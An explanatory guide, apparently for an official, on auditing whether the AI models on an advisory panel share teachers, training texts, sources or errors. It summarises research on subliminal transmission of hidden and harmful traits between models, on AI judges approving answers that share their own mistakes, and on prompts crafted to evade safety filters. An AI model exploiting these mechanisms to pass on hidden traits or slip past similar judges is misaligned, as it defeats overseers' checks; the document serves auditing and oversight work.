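The test will miss some shared teachers. It rarely recognises students of Llama-3.3-70B, for example, so if two members both learned from a model like that, it will probably miss both. The method also assumes a single teacher in the last stage of training, whereas the developers of Olmo and Nemotron used many models at many stages. And if one member learned from R1 and another from o1, their leading candidates will differ even if R1 itself learned from o1, so the auditor should check whether the leading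 candidates are related.

Access is the biggest obstacle. The method needs token probabilities from each panel member and from a version of that member that predates the distillation, and an outsider can usually get these only for open-weight models. The candidate teachers can be closed models, because the method needs only their text.

*Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the results depend on the choice of reference model. The paper reports a test on 12 public models that other groups had developed further from two of R1's students. On mathematics prompts, the method identified R1 as the teacher of all 12 when the reference was the version from before distillation, but of only three when the reference had already learned from R1. On two sets of conversation prompts, the method identified R1 for none of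 the models on one set and four on the other, even with the pre-distillation reference.

### Identifying a teacher from replies alone

Jang and colleagues' own method, SCOUT, needs only current replies. It replaces each word with its part of speech, so that "the clause applies" becomes determiner, noun, verb. It then counts runs of three to five of these labels to build a profile of each candidate teacher's sentence patterns, dropping the patterns that all the candidates use about equally often. Finally, it measures how closely the student's replies match each profile.

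Some candidate teachers write so conventionally that almost any text resembles theirs. SCOUT corrects for this by measuring how closely the other candidates match each candidate's profile. If a student matches a candidate's profile much more closely than the other candidates do, it probably learned from that candidate.

SCOUT traced all 12 descendants of R1's students to R1, with both mathematics and conversation prompts. Ten of the 12 had been trained further without any new replies from R1. SCOUT also correctly ruled out R1 for the two original models, from before distillation. It needs little text. With five mathematics prompts it was right for an average of 10.7 of the 12 descendants, and with 100 it was right for all of them.

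In a separate test, Jang and colleagues gave SCOUT the option of naming no teacher. It identified the teachers of 18 of 19 students trained on mathematics and 15 of 19 trained on conversation. When they removed the true teacher from the list, it named none of the others. These are strong results, but most of the models were small, and the test on descendants involved only one teacher.

SCOUT often can't tell a teacher from closely related models, such as successive versions of one model. That would matter in a lawsuit over copying, but less in auditing a panel. If two members both learned from some version of Claude, the official has reason to expect shared mistakes, whichever version it was.

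Jang and colleagues also found that further training on example answers can make an earlier teacher untraceable, so a negative result doesn't show that two members had separate teachers. An auditor should ask each member the questions directly, without the panel's prompt, because that prompt may impose a style that hides the teacher's.

### Weights and watermarks

*Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (Shi, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to identify a student model's teacher when the student's weights are public. The method uses those weights to create inputs on which the student gives confident answers, then compares the student's outputs on those inputs with each candidate teacher's. It substantially outperformed earlier methods, but the researchers tested it only on models that classify or generate images. It needs testing on language models before auditors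 rely on it for a panel of them.

A teacher model's developer can watermark its text to help detect students trained on it. The watermark uses a secret key to slightly shift the teacher's choice of tokens, in a pattern readers don't notice. Students trained on enough of this text reproduce traces of the pattern. *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) looks for these traces by comparing the student's text with text the teacher produced under the true key and under 999 decoy keys. If the student didn't learn from the watermarked text, the true key has a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching best.

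Chang and colleagues tried this on 1,200 students of one watermarked teacher. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, they detected 79% of the students when the watermark depended on one preceding token, and 45% when it depended on three. An older method detected 29% and 1.3% in the same two cases.

The test has to cover the subject that the student learned from the teacher. All the students had learned mathematics. With the harder watermark and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the researchers detected 83% of a group of 100 students when they tested with similar mathematics problems, but only 1% when they tested with ordinary chat, which is no better than chance. The official's auditor would therefore have to use questions about trade law.

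Detection also fell to chance when 10% or less of the training text carried the watermark. Later reinforcement learning did little to reduce detection, but further training on unmarked reasoning examples reduced it to about chance, even with the easier watermark.

Only the owner of the watermark key, or someone the owner authorises, can run this test. Anthropic has watermarked text from Claude models released since August 2026, according to Chang and colleagues, so it could check whether the other panel members learned from those models. Because Anthropic would have a commercial interest in the result, the auditor should choose the prompts and observe the test. The test can't detect teaching that took place before the developer introduced the watermark.

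| Method | What the auditor needs from the student | What the auditor needs from the teacher | Suitable panel members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with an earlier version | Token probabilities, now and before distillation | Replies, preferably with reasoning | Mostly open-weight models |
| Sentence patterns (SCOUT) | Replies | Replies | Any, if the candidate list is good |
| Comparison on constructed inputs | Weights | Outputs | None yet; tested only on image models |
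| Watermark | Replies | Watermarked text and the secret key | Any that learned from watermarked text |

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A supplier might admit to using a teacher model but say that it removed every doubtful statement from the teacher's text. Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, is a reason for caution about such assurances. They told a teacher model to love a particular animal, had it continue lists of numbers, and discarded any output that contained anything besides numbers. A student model trained on the remaining lists became more likely to name that animal as its favourite. They reported that more harmful traits passed from teacher to student in a similar way.

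Cloud and colleagues observed the effect only when the teacher and student had the same base model, meaning the same weights before the teacher acquired the trait. Their mathematical explanation is that if the student starts from the same weights as the teacher did, a sufficiently small training step towards the teacher's outputs, on any subject, moves the student's weights in the same general direction as the teacher's moved. This is not guaranteed when the starting weights differ.

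Two panel members with a common parent are therefore more exposed to this kind of transmission. DeepSeek's Qwen and Llama students have a different base from their teacher, R1, so R1 is unlikely to have passed hidden preferences to them in this way. It could still have passed on any false statements in the 800,000 examples.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning is fragile and comes from one training method, LoRA. LoRA saves computing power by leaving the original weights fixed and training a small set of additional ones, whose number depends on a setting called the rank. A Qwen student picked up a preference for cats most strongly at rank 8 and a preference for eagles most strongly at rank 64. Both preferences were weaker at much lower or higher ranks, and disappeared when the researchers trained all the model's weights.

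The result also depended on the prompt. Before training, the Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about animals. After training at rank 32 on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers when tested with the same standing prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% when tested without it.

These results make subliminal learning a less urgent concern when developers trained all the weights of each model on the panel. The same may not hold for commercial models, because Nief and colleagues worked with small open-weight models. Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect in models trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, but Nief and colleagues note that OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service works. An auditor can ask whether a supplier used LoRA to train a model on a teacher's outputs, and should test the models with the panel's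 actual prompt. Ordinary mistakes in the teacher's text are still the more likely problem.

### Finding a shared text

Two members can also share a mistake without a common teacher if both trained on the same mistaken commentary. An auditor can test for this with membership inference, a family of methods for finding out whether a model trained on a particular text. Models tend to predict texts from their training better than new ones, so the auditor checks whether each model assigns the commentary a higher probability than expected.

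The hard part is estimating how well a model would predict a text it never trained on. A commentary full of stock legal phrases and quotations from the treaty is easy to predict even for such a model. A reference model can correct for this, as in Rawat and colleagues' method, but only if it did not train on the commentary. The auditor can seldom be sure of that with a public text.

Dataset inference, which Maini and colleagues proposed for language models in 2024, combines weak evidence from many texts. Suppose a legal publisher posted 500 chapters online and has 500 similar drafts that it never released. If a model predicts the posted chapters consistently better than the drafts, it probably trained on them, even if no single chapter would prove it. The two groups must be alike in everything but publication. If the posted chapters are older, the model may predict them better because the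 drafts discuss newer cases.

Neither approach offers auditors a routine test in 2026. Rawat and colleagues say distillation is hard to detect partly because membership inference is difficult in modern language models. In their experiments with 19 student models, a standard membership score based on each text's least likely tokens identified the teacher only twice. This evidence is indirect because they were looking for a teacher's influence in new replies, not for exact training texts. To test a panel, an auditor would also need token probabilities from every model whose training texts are in question. Asking the supplier is simpler if it will disclose its sources.

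The audit's own test questions may be among the shared texts. Adhikesaven and colleagues found 43 links in which GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fed into training, and 25 in which developers used it for evaluation. If all the official's models were trained on the test questions, they may agree on the right answers in the audit but still make the same mistakes on new questions.

### Whether the shared text caused the shared error

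Suppose the treaty gives an importer 60 days to object to a ruling, a popular commentary says 90, and two models on the panel answer 90. Even proof that both trained on the commentary would not show that it caused the mistake. An earlier version of the treaty may have allowed 90 days, or the same mistake may appear on many law firms' websites. The models may also have confused the treaty with a better-known one. Training texts often contradict one another, and a model trained on a false statement may still give the right answer.

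The most direct test is to train a model twice, with and without the commentary, and compare the answers. A developer could do this with a small model, but the result might not carry over to larger models, and retraining the models on the official's panel would be far too expensive.

A cheaper test is to collect 40 of the commentary's other mistakes that appear nowhere else, along with 40 similar mistakes from a rival commentary that neither member is likely to have trained on. If both members repeat 20 of the first commentary's mistakes and only 2 of the rival's, the first commentary is probably the source. They may have learned the mistakes from a website that copied it or a teacher that trained on it, but the official's two members would still share a source of error. If they repeat only 2 from each, the 90-day answer probably has another cause.

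To test whether two models learned the same false statements from a shared teacher, the auditor can put the questions that both got wrong to the suspected teacher and to unrelated models of similar ability. If the teacher gives the same wrong answers and the unrelated models don't, the teacher is a plausible source. If the unrelated models make the same mistakes, the questions may simply be hard. Neither similar sentence patterns nor a high score shows that the two models learned the same false statements.

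## Testing whether models fail alike more often than difficulty explains

Two of the official's models might misread the same treaty clause because they learned from the same commentary, or because the clause is badly drafted. To tell the two apart, an auditor first has to work out how many shared mistakes difficulty alone would produce. Software engineers faced this problem in the 1980s, when they hoped to make critical programs safer by having several teams write the same program separately and taking a majority vote of the programs' results.

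### Separately written programs that failed together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved that separately written programs can be expected to fail independently only if every input is equally hard. The same reasoning applies to AI models. Suppose an auditor asks two models with nothing in common 100 treaty questions, 50 plain and 50 obscure. Neither model misses a plain question, but each misses 40% of the obscure ones at random. Each model gets 20 questions wrong, so an auditor who ignored difficulty would expect both to be wrong on 4 (20% of 20% of 100). Both will be wrong on about 8 (40% of 40% of 50), which gives an error correlation of 0.25.

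In Eckhardt and Lee's theory, two programs fail together more often than chance predicts, by an amount equal to the variance of the error rate across inputs. Here the error rate is 0 on half the questions and 0.4 on the other half, so the variance is 0.04, or 4 more joint failures per 100 questions than chance predicts. Even a small variance matters when programs rarely fail. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's invented examples, a vote among five programs fails about 100 times less often than a single program. If the programs failed independently, the vote would fail more than 100,000 times less often.

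In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson ran every program on the same million random test cases. Six programs never failed, and each of the others succeeded on more than 99% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as the roughly 126 their formula predicts for independent failures. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. A shared classroom can't explain the common faults that Knight and Leveson first examined, because all of those faults involved programs from both universities.

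*Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) traced the failures to their causes. Some programmers had made equivalent logical errors, while others had made apparently different errors that caused failures on the same unusual inputs. Two models that miss the same treaty question may likewise have erred for unrelated reasons, so an auditor should compare their wrong answers as well as count them.

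Supporters of the voting method criticised the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI models as the programmers. They obtained 48 working programs from five coding tools. At least two of the programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Most of the faulty programs made the same geometric mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

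Using different tools did little to prevent joint failure. Among pairs of faulty programs from different tools, 87 of 158 failed on exactly the same inputs. The AI models may have learned this mistake from common training texts, but the students of the 1980s had no such texts and their programs also failed together, so joint failure alone is not evidence of a shared origin.

### How often models give the same wrong answer

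In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) calculated how often each pair of models chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. They used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards, HuggingFace's, with 349 models, and Stanford's Helm, with 71.

| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer, average pair | Expected from random guessing | Extra agreement if from the same company | Extra agreement if both models are unusually accurate |
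|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 42% | 13% | 6.6 points | 5 points |
| Helm | 60% | 33% | 2.2 points | 13.5 points |

The last column compares two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average with two average models. On HuggingFace, where the models' designs are public, pairs with the same base architecture also agreed 7.6 points more. These are separate effects from one regression, so accurate models from different companies still tend to choose the same wrong answers. In a third test, 20 models rated how well job applicants fitted job descriptions, and the more accurate models again made more similar errors.

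One pair, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, stood out by giving the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, which were about 22% of all the questions. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models. An auditor who found such a pair on a panel should ask the suppliers again about a common parent or teacher model and return to the tests for one.

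For most pairs of models, random guessing is too low a baseline. A good examiner writes wrong options that tempt people who half understand the subject, and two unrelated models may pick the same one. Accurate models miss mainly the hardest questions, where such an option may be especially tempting. When the answer key is wrong, accurate models will also agree with each other and be marked wrong. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't account for harder questions or for wrong answers that are close to right.

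*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) analysed data from the same two leaderboards with a statistical model that gives every question its own difficulty, and much of the apparent correlation between models disappeared. A report that two panel members' errors are "more alike than chance" therefore means little unless the auditor explains how they calculated chance.

Models also share errors on questions without answer options. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on estimating quantities and found an average correlation of 0.83 between models' item-level errors. A few items of extreme size inflated that figure, and more robust measures gave 0.64 to 0.67. Errors were not distinguishably more alike within model families than between them, which suggests that much of the shared error came from the items or from something all the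 families had in common.

### Correcting for accuracy

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a similarity score that corrects for accuracy. They call it CAPA, for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement. It has the same form as error consistency:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The difference lies in what counts as agreement. Error consistency treats two wrong answers as agreement even if they are different answers, whereas CAPA requires the same answer. It can also use the probability that each model gives to every option, but an auditor with black-box access can simply give the chosen option a probability of 1. For two models with accuracies a₁ and a₂ on questions with m options, the expected agreement is

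a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(m − 1)

The first term is the chance that both models are right, and the second is the chance that both pick the same wrong option.

Suppose two panel members each miss 20 of 100 four-option questions, and 12 of the questions they miss are the same. Their expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or 0.653. If they choose the same wrong option on all 12, they agree on 84 questions and CAPA is 0.54. If they choose the same one on only 4, they agree on 76 questions and CAPA is 0.31. Error consistency is 0.5 in both cases.

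Goel and colleagues calculated CAPA for 130 models on two sets of hard questions. They sorted the models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same band, to reduce the influence of distillation and further training. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes were. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern. Both results suggest that if a buyer assembles a panel from each company's best model, its members will tend to make similar mistakes.

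Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so Goel and colleagues concluded that difficulty was not an important cause of the rise in similarity among better models. Difficulty can still affect the score of a particular pair. The two unrelated models that each miss 40% of the obscure treaty questions would have a CAPA of about 0.15 if they picked wrong options at random, purely because some questions are harder than others. To find out whether two members fail alike for some other reason, an auditor has to allow for the difficulty of each question.

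### An audit that allows for difficulty

The audit that Kuai and colleagues published in April 2026 first tests whether two models fail on the same questions too often, and then whether they choose the same wrong option too often.

For each pair of models, the auditor estimates a question's difficulty as the share of the other models that got it wrong. Leaving out the pair keeps their own failures from raising the estimate. The auditor then fits a logistic regression for each model to estimate its probability of failing at each level of difficulty. Multiplying the two models' probabilities gives the chance that both fail if only difficulty connects their errors.

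Suppose the auditor tests Members 1 and 2 on five questions, with ten other models for comparison. The invented results below show the calculation.

| Question | Other models that failed | Member 1's chance of failing | Member 2's chance of failing | Expected joint failure | Did both fail? | Difference | Weight | Difference × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | Yes | 0.99 | 1.0 | 0.990 |
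| 2 | 2 of 10 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 | No | −0.06 | 0.8 | −0.048 |
| 3 | 5 of 10 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 | Yes | 0.70 | 0.5 | 0.350 |
| 4 | 8 of 10 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 | No | −0.64 | 0.2 | −0.128 |
| 5 | 10 of 10 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | Yes | 0.19 | 0.0 | 0.000 |

The difference is 1 minus the expected figure if both members failed, and otherwise 0 minus the expected figure. The weight is the share of other models that got the question right, so a joint failure on an easy question counts most. The average of the last column, 0.23, is the pair's score, which Kuai and colleagues call the Behavioral Entanglement Index. If only difficulty connected the two members' errors, the score would be zero on average.

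The auditor would normally estimate the p-value by simulation, but five questions are few enough to calculate it exactly. If the members failed independently at the rates in the table, they would score at least 0.23 about 1.5% of the time, mostly because a joint failure on question 1 or 2 is unlikely.

The second part considers only the questions that both members missed. For each question, the auditor uses the other models that missed it to estimate each wrong option's share of the wrong answers, first adding one vote to every wrong option so that no share is zero. The sum of the squared shares is c, the chance that two independent wrong answers match. A match scores 1 − c and a mismatch scores −c, and the auditor multiplies each score by −log c, which is larger when a match is less likely. The sum of these weighted scores, divided by the total number of questions, is the Cumulative Information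 Gain.

On question 1, none of the other models failed, so each of the three wrong options has a popularity of one third and c is 0.33. If Members 1 and 2 chose the same wrong option, the match adds 0.73 to the sum. On question 5, suppose eight of the other models chose one wrong option and two more chose one each of the other wrong options. The popularities are then 9/13, 2/13 and 2/13, and c is 0.53. A match adds only 0.30, because most of the models that missed the question chose the same option. A simulation again shows how likely the total is to arise by chance.

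A panel of five is too small for this audit on its own. Each pair would leave only three other models to measure difficulty, so the auditor could sort questions into just four levels. The official's auditor should therefore put the same questions to a larger pool of outside models. The second part also needs multiple-choice questions, or at least open answers that the auditor can sort into a few mistakes, such as "90 days" and "no time limit".

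### What the audit found in 18 models

Kuai and colleagues applied the audit to 18 models from the GPT, Claude, Qwen, Llama, Gemini and DeepSeek families, using 1,000 biology and psychology questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test. Llama-3-70B and Llama-3.1-70B, successive models from Meta, had the highest score in both parts. The pair scored 0.0525 in the first part, a weighted excess of about 52 joint failures in 1,000 questions.

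The second-highest-scoring pair in the first part came from different companies: Meta's Llama-2-70B and Alibaba's Qwen1.5-110B scored 0.040, higher than the 0.033 for Llama-2-70B and Llama-3-70B, both from Meta. The ten highest-scoring pairs included only Llama and Qwen models.

The second part linked models from a different set of companies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored 0.0525 for choosing the same wrong options, slightly higher than GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini at 0.0523. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 scored 0.047, and DeepSeek V2.5 and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.050. All these links remained statistically significant after the correction for multiple testing. Developers have since replaced most of these models, so an auditor should treat the pairs as examples and test the current panel.

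An auditor can't use the scores to rank pairs that differ in accuracy. Two members that are each wrong on 5% of questions can't score above 0.05 in the first part, even if they make every mistake together, because the score can't exceed their joint error rate. A pair of very accurate models may therefore look safer than the two Llamas even if neither model would catch the other's mistakes. The auditor should report each score beside both members' error rates and their joint error rate.

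The scores did predict how reliably one model judged another. Kuai and colleagues had three of the models mark the others' answers to separate law and business questions. The higher a judge and a model scored in either part of the audit, the less reliable the judge's approval of that model's answers tended to be, with a rank correlation of about 0.5. The link was slightly weaker on mathematics problems. Without the extra weight for easy questions, however, the correlation for the first part fell from 0.51 to 0.29 on the law and business questions and almost to zero on the mathematics. Kuai and colleagues tried six strengths of weighting, and the one used for their main results gave the strongest correlations on both sets, so the true link may be somewhat weaker.

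Goel and colleagues found the same tendency using CAPA. All nine judges they tested gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. This could affect products such as OpenRouter's Fusion and Microsoft's Council, in which a further model compares the members' answers. If that model makes the same mistakes as one member, it may favor that member's answer when the panel disagrees.

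### Mistakes that the whole pool makes

In the worked example, question 5 adds nothing to the first score, although both members and all ten other models got it wrong. The audit treats a question that every other model fails as the hardest possible and gives it a weight of zero. But the question may be easy for anyone who has read the treaty, and the models may all have failed it because they learned from the same false web page. A mistake therefore counts less the more widely it has spread. The 17 mathematics problems that all 67 of Chen's models missed would not have affected any pair's score.

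The second part of the audit counts such mistakes but gives them little weight. If all ten other models had chosen the same wrong option on question 5, a match between Members 1 and 2 would add only 0.09, compared with 0.73 on question 1. With a larger pool, the match would add even less.

Knight and Leveson's experiment had a similar gap. They compared each program's output with that of a carefully tested reference program, and acknowledged that they would have missed a fault common to all 27 programs and the reference. The official's auditor can detect mistakes that every model makes if the answer key comes from tribunal rulings and not from another model. But the auditor still needs some other measure of difficulty to decide whether such a mistake is suspicious.

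People's answers can provide a separate measure of difficulty. If most trade lawyers answer a question correctly and every model fails it, the question is not hard in the ordinary sense. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025) gives an example from a Japanese quiz. The answer was a lantern, and 67% of people got it right, but GPT-4o often answered "torch".

However, human difficulty is only a rough guide to what is hard for models. *The Shared Word* (2026) tested models on Dutch word puzzles and found that they generally did better on puzzles that more people solved. But GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles on which all three human judgments were wrong. An auditor who used only human difficulty to calculate expected joint failures would therefore overestimate them on some questions and underestimate them on others. It is safer to keep the pool's measure for the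 main test and use people's answers to pick out questions for closer reading.

People's wrong answers are useful too. Across 502 reading questions in *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026), the correlation between how often models and people chose each wrong option was only 0.315. *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) found that models acting as pupils could predict whether real pupils would get a question wrong, but were poor at predicting which wrong answer they would choose. If all the official's models choose an option that hardly any lawyer does, the cause is probably something the models have in common, which could be a false text or a weakness of language models in general.

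Another way to expose a mistake the whole pool shares is to add models that are unlikely to have learned it. Suppose every current model says that importers have 90 days to object, and the auditor suspects they learned this from a commentary published in 2023. If a model trained only on texts from before 2023 correctly answers 60 days, the mistake probably entered the training texts in 2023 or later. If the older model is also wrong, the auditor learns little, because older models make more mistakes of every kind. A model trained on a separate collection, such as one mainly in another language, could serve the same purpose, though completely separate collections are rare.

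Questions built on a commentary's known mistakes help an auditor trace an error to its source, and they can also reveal a mistake common to the whole pool. The auditor predicts the exact wrong answer in advance, so doesn't need the pool's results to estimate how hard the question is. If all five members give the predicted answer to questions that the treaty's text plainly settles, their agreement is evidence of a shared source even if every other model gives that answer too.

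If these questions are multiple-choice, people should write the wrong options. *Before Words, Beyond Speech* (2026) tested models on questions that each had one wrong option written by an expert and two written by a Qwen model. When models answered wrongly, they chose the expert's option 22% of the time, compared with 33% for an even split. Other models' wrong answers favored the machine-written options almost as much as Qwen models' did. Such options could make models from different companies look more closely related than they are.

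### Association and cause

Kuai and colleagues state that their audit detects association but doesn't establish its cause. Two members can share a weakness unrelated to their origins. *AI Cartography* (2026) shows mathematically that a common quirk, such as favouring certain answer options or misreading a format instruction, leaves correlated errors even after the analysis allows for ability and difficulty. The auditor can check for some of these quirks by shuffling the options, rewording the instructions and repeating the test. If two members' joint failures disappear when the order of the options changes, a false text is an unlikely explanation.

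A single figure for difficulty can also mislead. Suppose two members are both good at tariff questions and poor at food-safety questions, while the rest of the pool has the opposite strengths. The audit will find more joint failures on food safety than difficulty explains, because most other models succeed there. The two members may have trained on the same narrow set of legal texts, or their developers may have independently neglected the subject.

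The cause of shared failures may not matter at first to an official who wants to know whether agreement is reliable. Knight and Leveson held that when their programs are in operation, a failure on the same input matters whatever its cause. But an auditor who knows the cause can predict where else the members will fail together. If they share a commentary, the auditor can test them on its other mistakes. If they share a parent model, replacing one of them may help. If the questions are hard, a replacement from another company may do no better, and the official should take those questions to a lawyer.

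### Reweighting or replacing members

Kuai and colleagues also tried to use the scores to improve a panel's vote. Their panel consisted of three models that judged whether other models' answers were correct. Each judge's vote had a weight proportional to

q^κ × exp(−η₁R − η₂T)

Here q is the judge's accuracy, R is its average similarity to the other judges, and T is its similarity to the model whose answer it is judging. The researchers chose the exponent κ and the penalties η₁ and η₂ using 500 questions with known answers, then tested the weighted vote on another 500.

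| Method | Accuracy | Precision (share of approved answers that were correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 84.7% | 87.0% |
| Weighting by accuracy alone | 88.1% | 89.1% |
| Weighting by accuracy and similarity | 88.2% | 89.6% |

The paper's headline gain of 3.5 percentage points in accuracy came almost entirely from giving better judges more weight, which gained 3.4 points without any measure of similarity. Adding similarity raised accuracy by another 0.1 points and precision by 0.5 points. These differences, from one test with three judges, are too small to show that measuring similarity is worth the extra work.

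Reweighting also can't help an official who acts only when all five models agree. The official worries most about unanimous mistakes, and a unanimous answer wins whatever the weights.

Replacing a panel member can change how often the members fail together. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended Eckhardt and Lee's theory to programs written by deliberately different methods. They showed that using different methods makes joint failures rarer, and could in theory make them rarer than if the programs failed independently. This would happen if the inputs that were hard for one method tended to be easy for another.

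Mixing models seems to bring part of that benefit in practice. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models write programs for 224 problems. A majority vote among five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain they calculated for independent failures. When one model wrote all the programs, the vote achieved less than 30% of the possible gain. In their calculation, they treated all the tests of a given program as equally hard, so some of the shortfall reflects difficulty rather than a link between the models.

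The official's auditor can apply this when choosing a replacement. Suppose the current members all miss the same 12 of 300 test questions, and two candidates for a seat are equally accurate overall. If one gets 7 of those 12 right and the other gets 1, adding the first would prevent more of the panel's unanimous wrong answers. The auditor should confirm the difference on new questions, because a candidate chosen on only 12 questions may have been lucky.

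## Checking shared channels: sources, hosting, routing and exchanged answers

Replacing a panel member does little good if the new model reads the same wrong page as the old one. Tests of weights or writing style can't reveal a shared source, so the auditor has to examine the panel as it runs. That usually means questioning several companies, because the developer, the host and the application builder can each generally see only the part of the system they manage, as Neumann and Singh point out in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*.

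### Members that read the same sources

The best-known case involves the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that published 3.6 million articles in 2024. In a test for NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) found that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. They reported the results in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*. According to Daly, in *Researchers Reveal How Russia’s Propaganda Network “Infects” Leading AI Chatbots*, they put 15 claims to each chatbot in three styles of prompt, and seven of the ten chatbots cited Pravda pages.

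Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower figure. They put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok, eight times each, and only 21 of the 416 replies (5%) supported the false claim. Pravda sites appeared in 34 replies, almost always when the prompt concerned a detail that mainstream outlets had not covered. They conclude that the main cause is "data voids", subjects on which reliable pages are scarce, rather than a successful campaign to manipulate the models. They also criticise NewsGuard for withholding its full set of prompts and for using obscure ones designed to evade safety filters. An official's question about an obscure treaty clause may well fall into a data void.

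Neither percentage shows how often a panel would be unanimously wrong. If ten chatbots each repeat 5 of 15 false claims, they may all repeat the same five or each repeat a different five, so the auditor needs the results for each claim. In Alyukov and colleagues' test, Gemini alone gave 14 of the 21 replies that supported a false claim, so a panel of the four chatbots would usually have disagreed.

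Later tests give no settled rate either. The news site Mezha reports that another NewsGuard test in 2025 found false claims in 35% of answers, up from 18% a year earlier. NewsGuard attributed the rise to chatbots having begun to search the web for questions they used to decline. The rate ranged from 10% for Claude to 57% for Inflection's Pi. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that by August 2026 popular chatbots mostly debunked planted claims, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. But in the same month the British fact-checkers Full Fact (2026) reported that several models repeated false claims even after Full Fact had published corrections. An auditor should therefore test the current panel on the subject it will advise on.

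### Measuring the overlap

To find shared sources directly, the auditor logs every page each member retrieves, including pages it doesn't cite. For each pair of members, the auditor then divides the number of pages both retrieved by the number at least one retrieved. If one member retrieves eight pages and the other six, with two in common, the overlap is 2/12, or 17%.

One run isn't enough, because an assistant may search differently each time. When *Ask Again* (2026) repeated questions, Perplexity used the same search query every time in 298 of 400 sets of repeats, but ChatGPT did so in 2. The auditor should therefore run each member twice and compare the overlap between two members with the overlap between each member's own two runs.

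Published comparisons find that assistants cite mostly different pages. In *Scoring With the Engine* (2026), 509 of 528 cited pages appeared in the answers of only one of four services (ChatGPT, Copilot, Google and Perplexity), and no page appeared in all four. The overlap tends to be larger on niche subjects, where *Navigating the Shift* (2026) found that AI search tools drew on the same few specialised sites. Assistants also share some general sites. Wikipedia was the most cited site for both OpenAI's Search GPT and Google's AI Overviews in *Answer Bubbles* (2026).

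Low overlap in cited pages can be misleading, since different pages may carry the same mistake. If five law firms' websites copy one commentary, five panel members can cite five pages and still depend on one author. That author may be an AI model. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) collected 2,848 replies from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and an AI-text detector classed about 16% of the distinct sources they cited as machine-written, according to the summary in *User First Intelligence* (2026). Such detectors make mistakes, but if even half of those pages are machine-written, one model's error can reach the others through many pages. For each wrong answer that several members give, the auditor should trace the false sentence back to the earliest page that contains it.

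An official who checks the panel's answer with an ordinary web search may be consulting the same pages the panel used. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) found that, on medical questions, Google's AI Overviews cited 44.4% of the pages in Google's top five results. One way to get more varied sources is to add a panel member that searches a different part of the web. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), Chinese AI search services rarely cited the English-language sites selected for the study, apart from technical ones. However, Chinese pages may not explain the official's treaty correctly.

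### A marker test

If logs are incomplete or a supplier refuses to share them, the auditor can place a harmless invented fact, called a marker, in one source and see which members repeat it. For example, a marker might state that importers must print Form 88-K on pale green paper. A marker should not contradict anything else the members can read, and no member should be able to guess it.

The test needs a private copy of the system, because a marker on the public web could mislead real importers and end up in the training texts of future models. For a document store, the auditor adds the marker to one file in the copy. For a web search tool, the copy can add one invented page containing the marker to the real search results. The panel members must not see one another's answers during the test, or one may repeat a marker from another's answer.

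Suppose the auditor makes 40 markers and puts ten in the ministry's document store, ten in the results of search index X and ten in those of index Y. The auditor doesn't place the last ten anywhere, to check that members don't produce markers by guessing. The invented results below show how many markers from each group of ten a member repeated.

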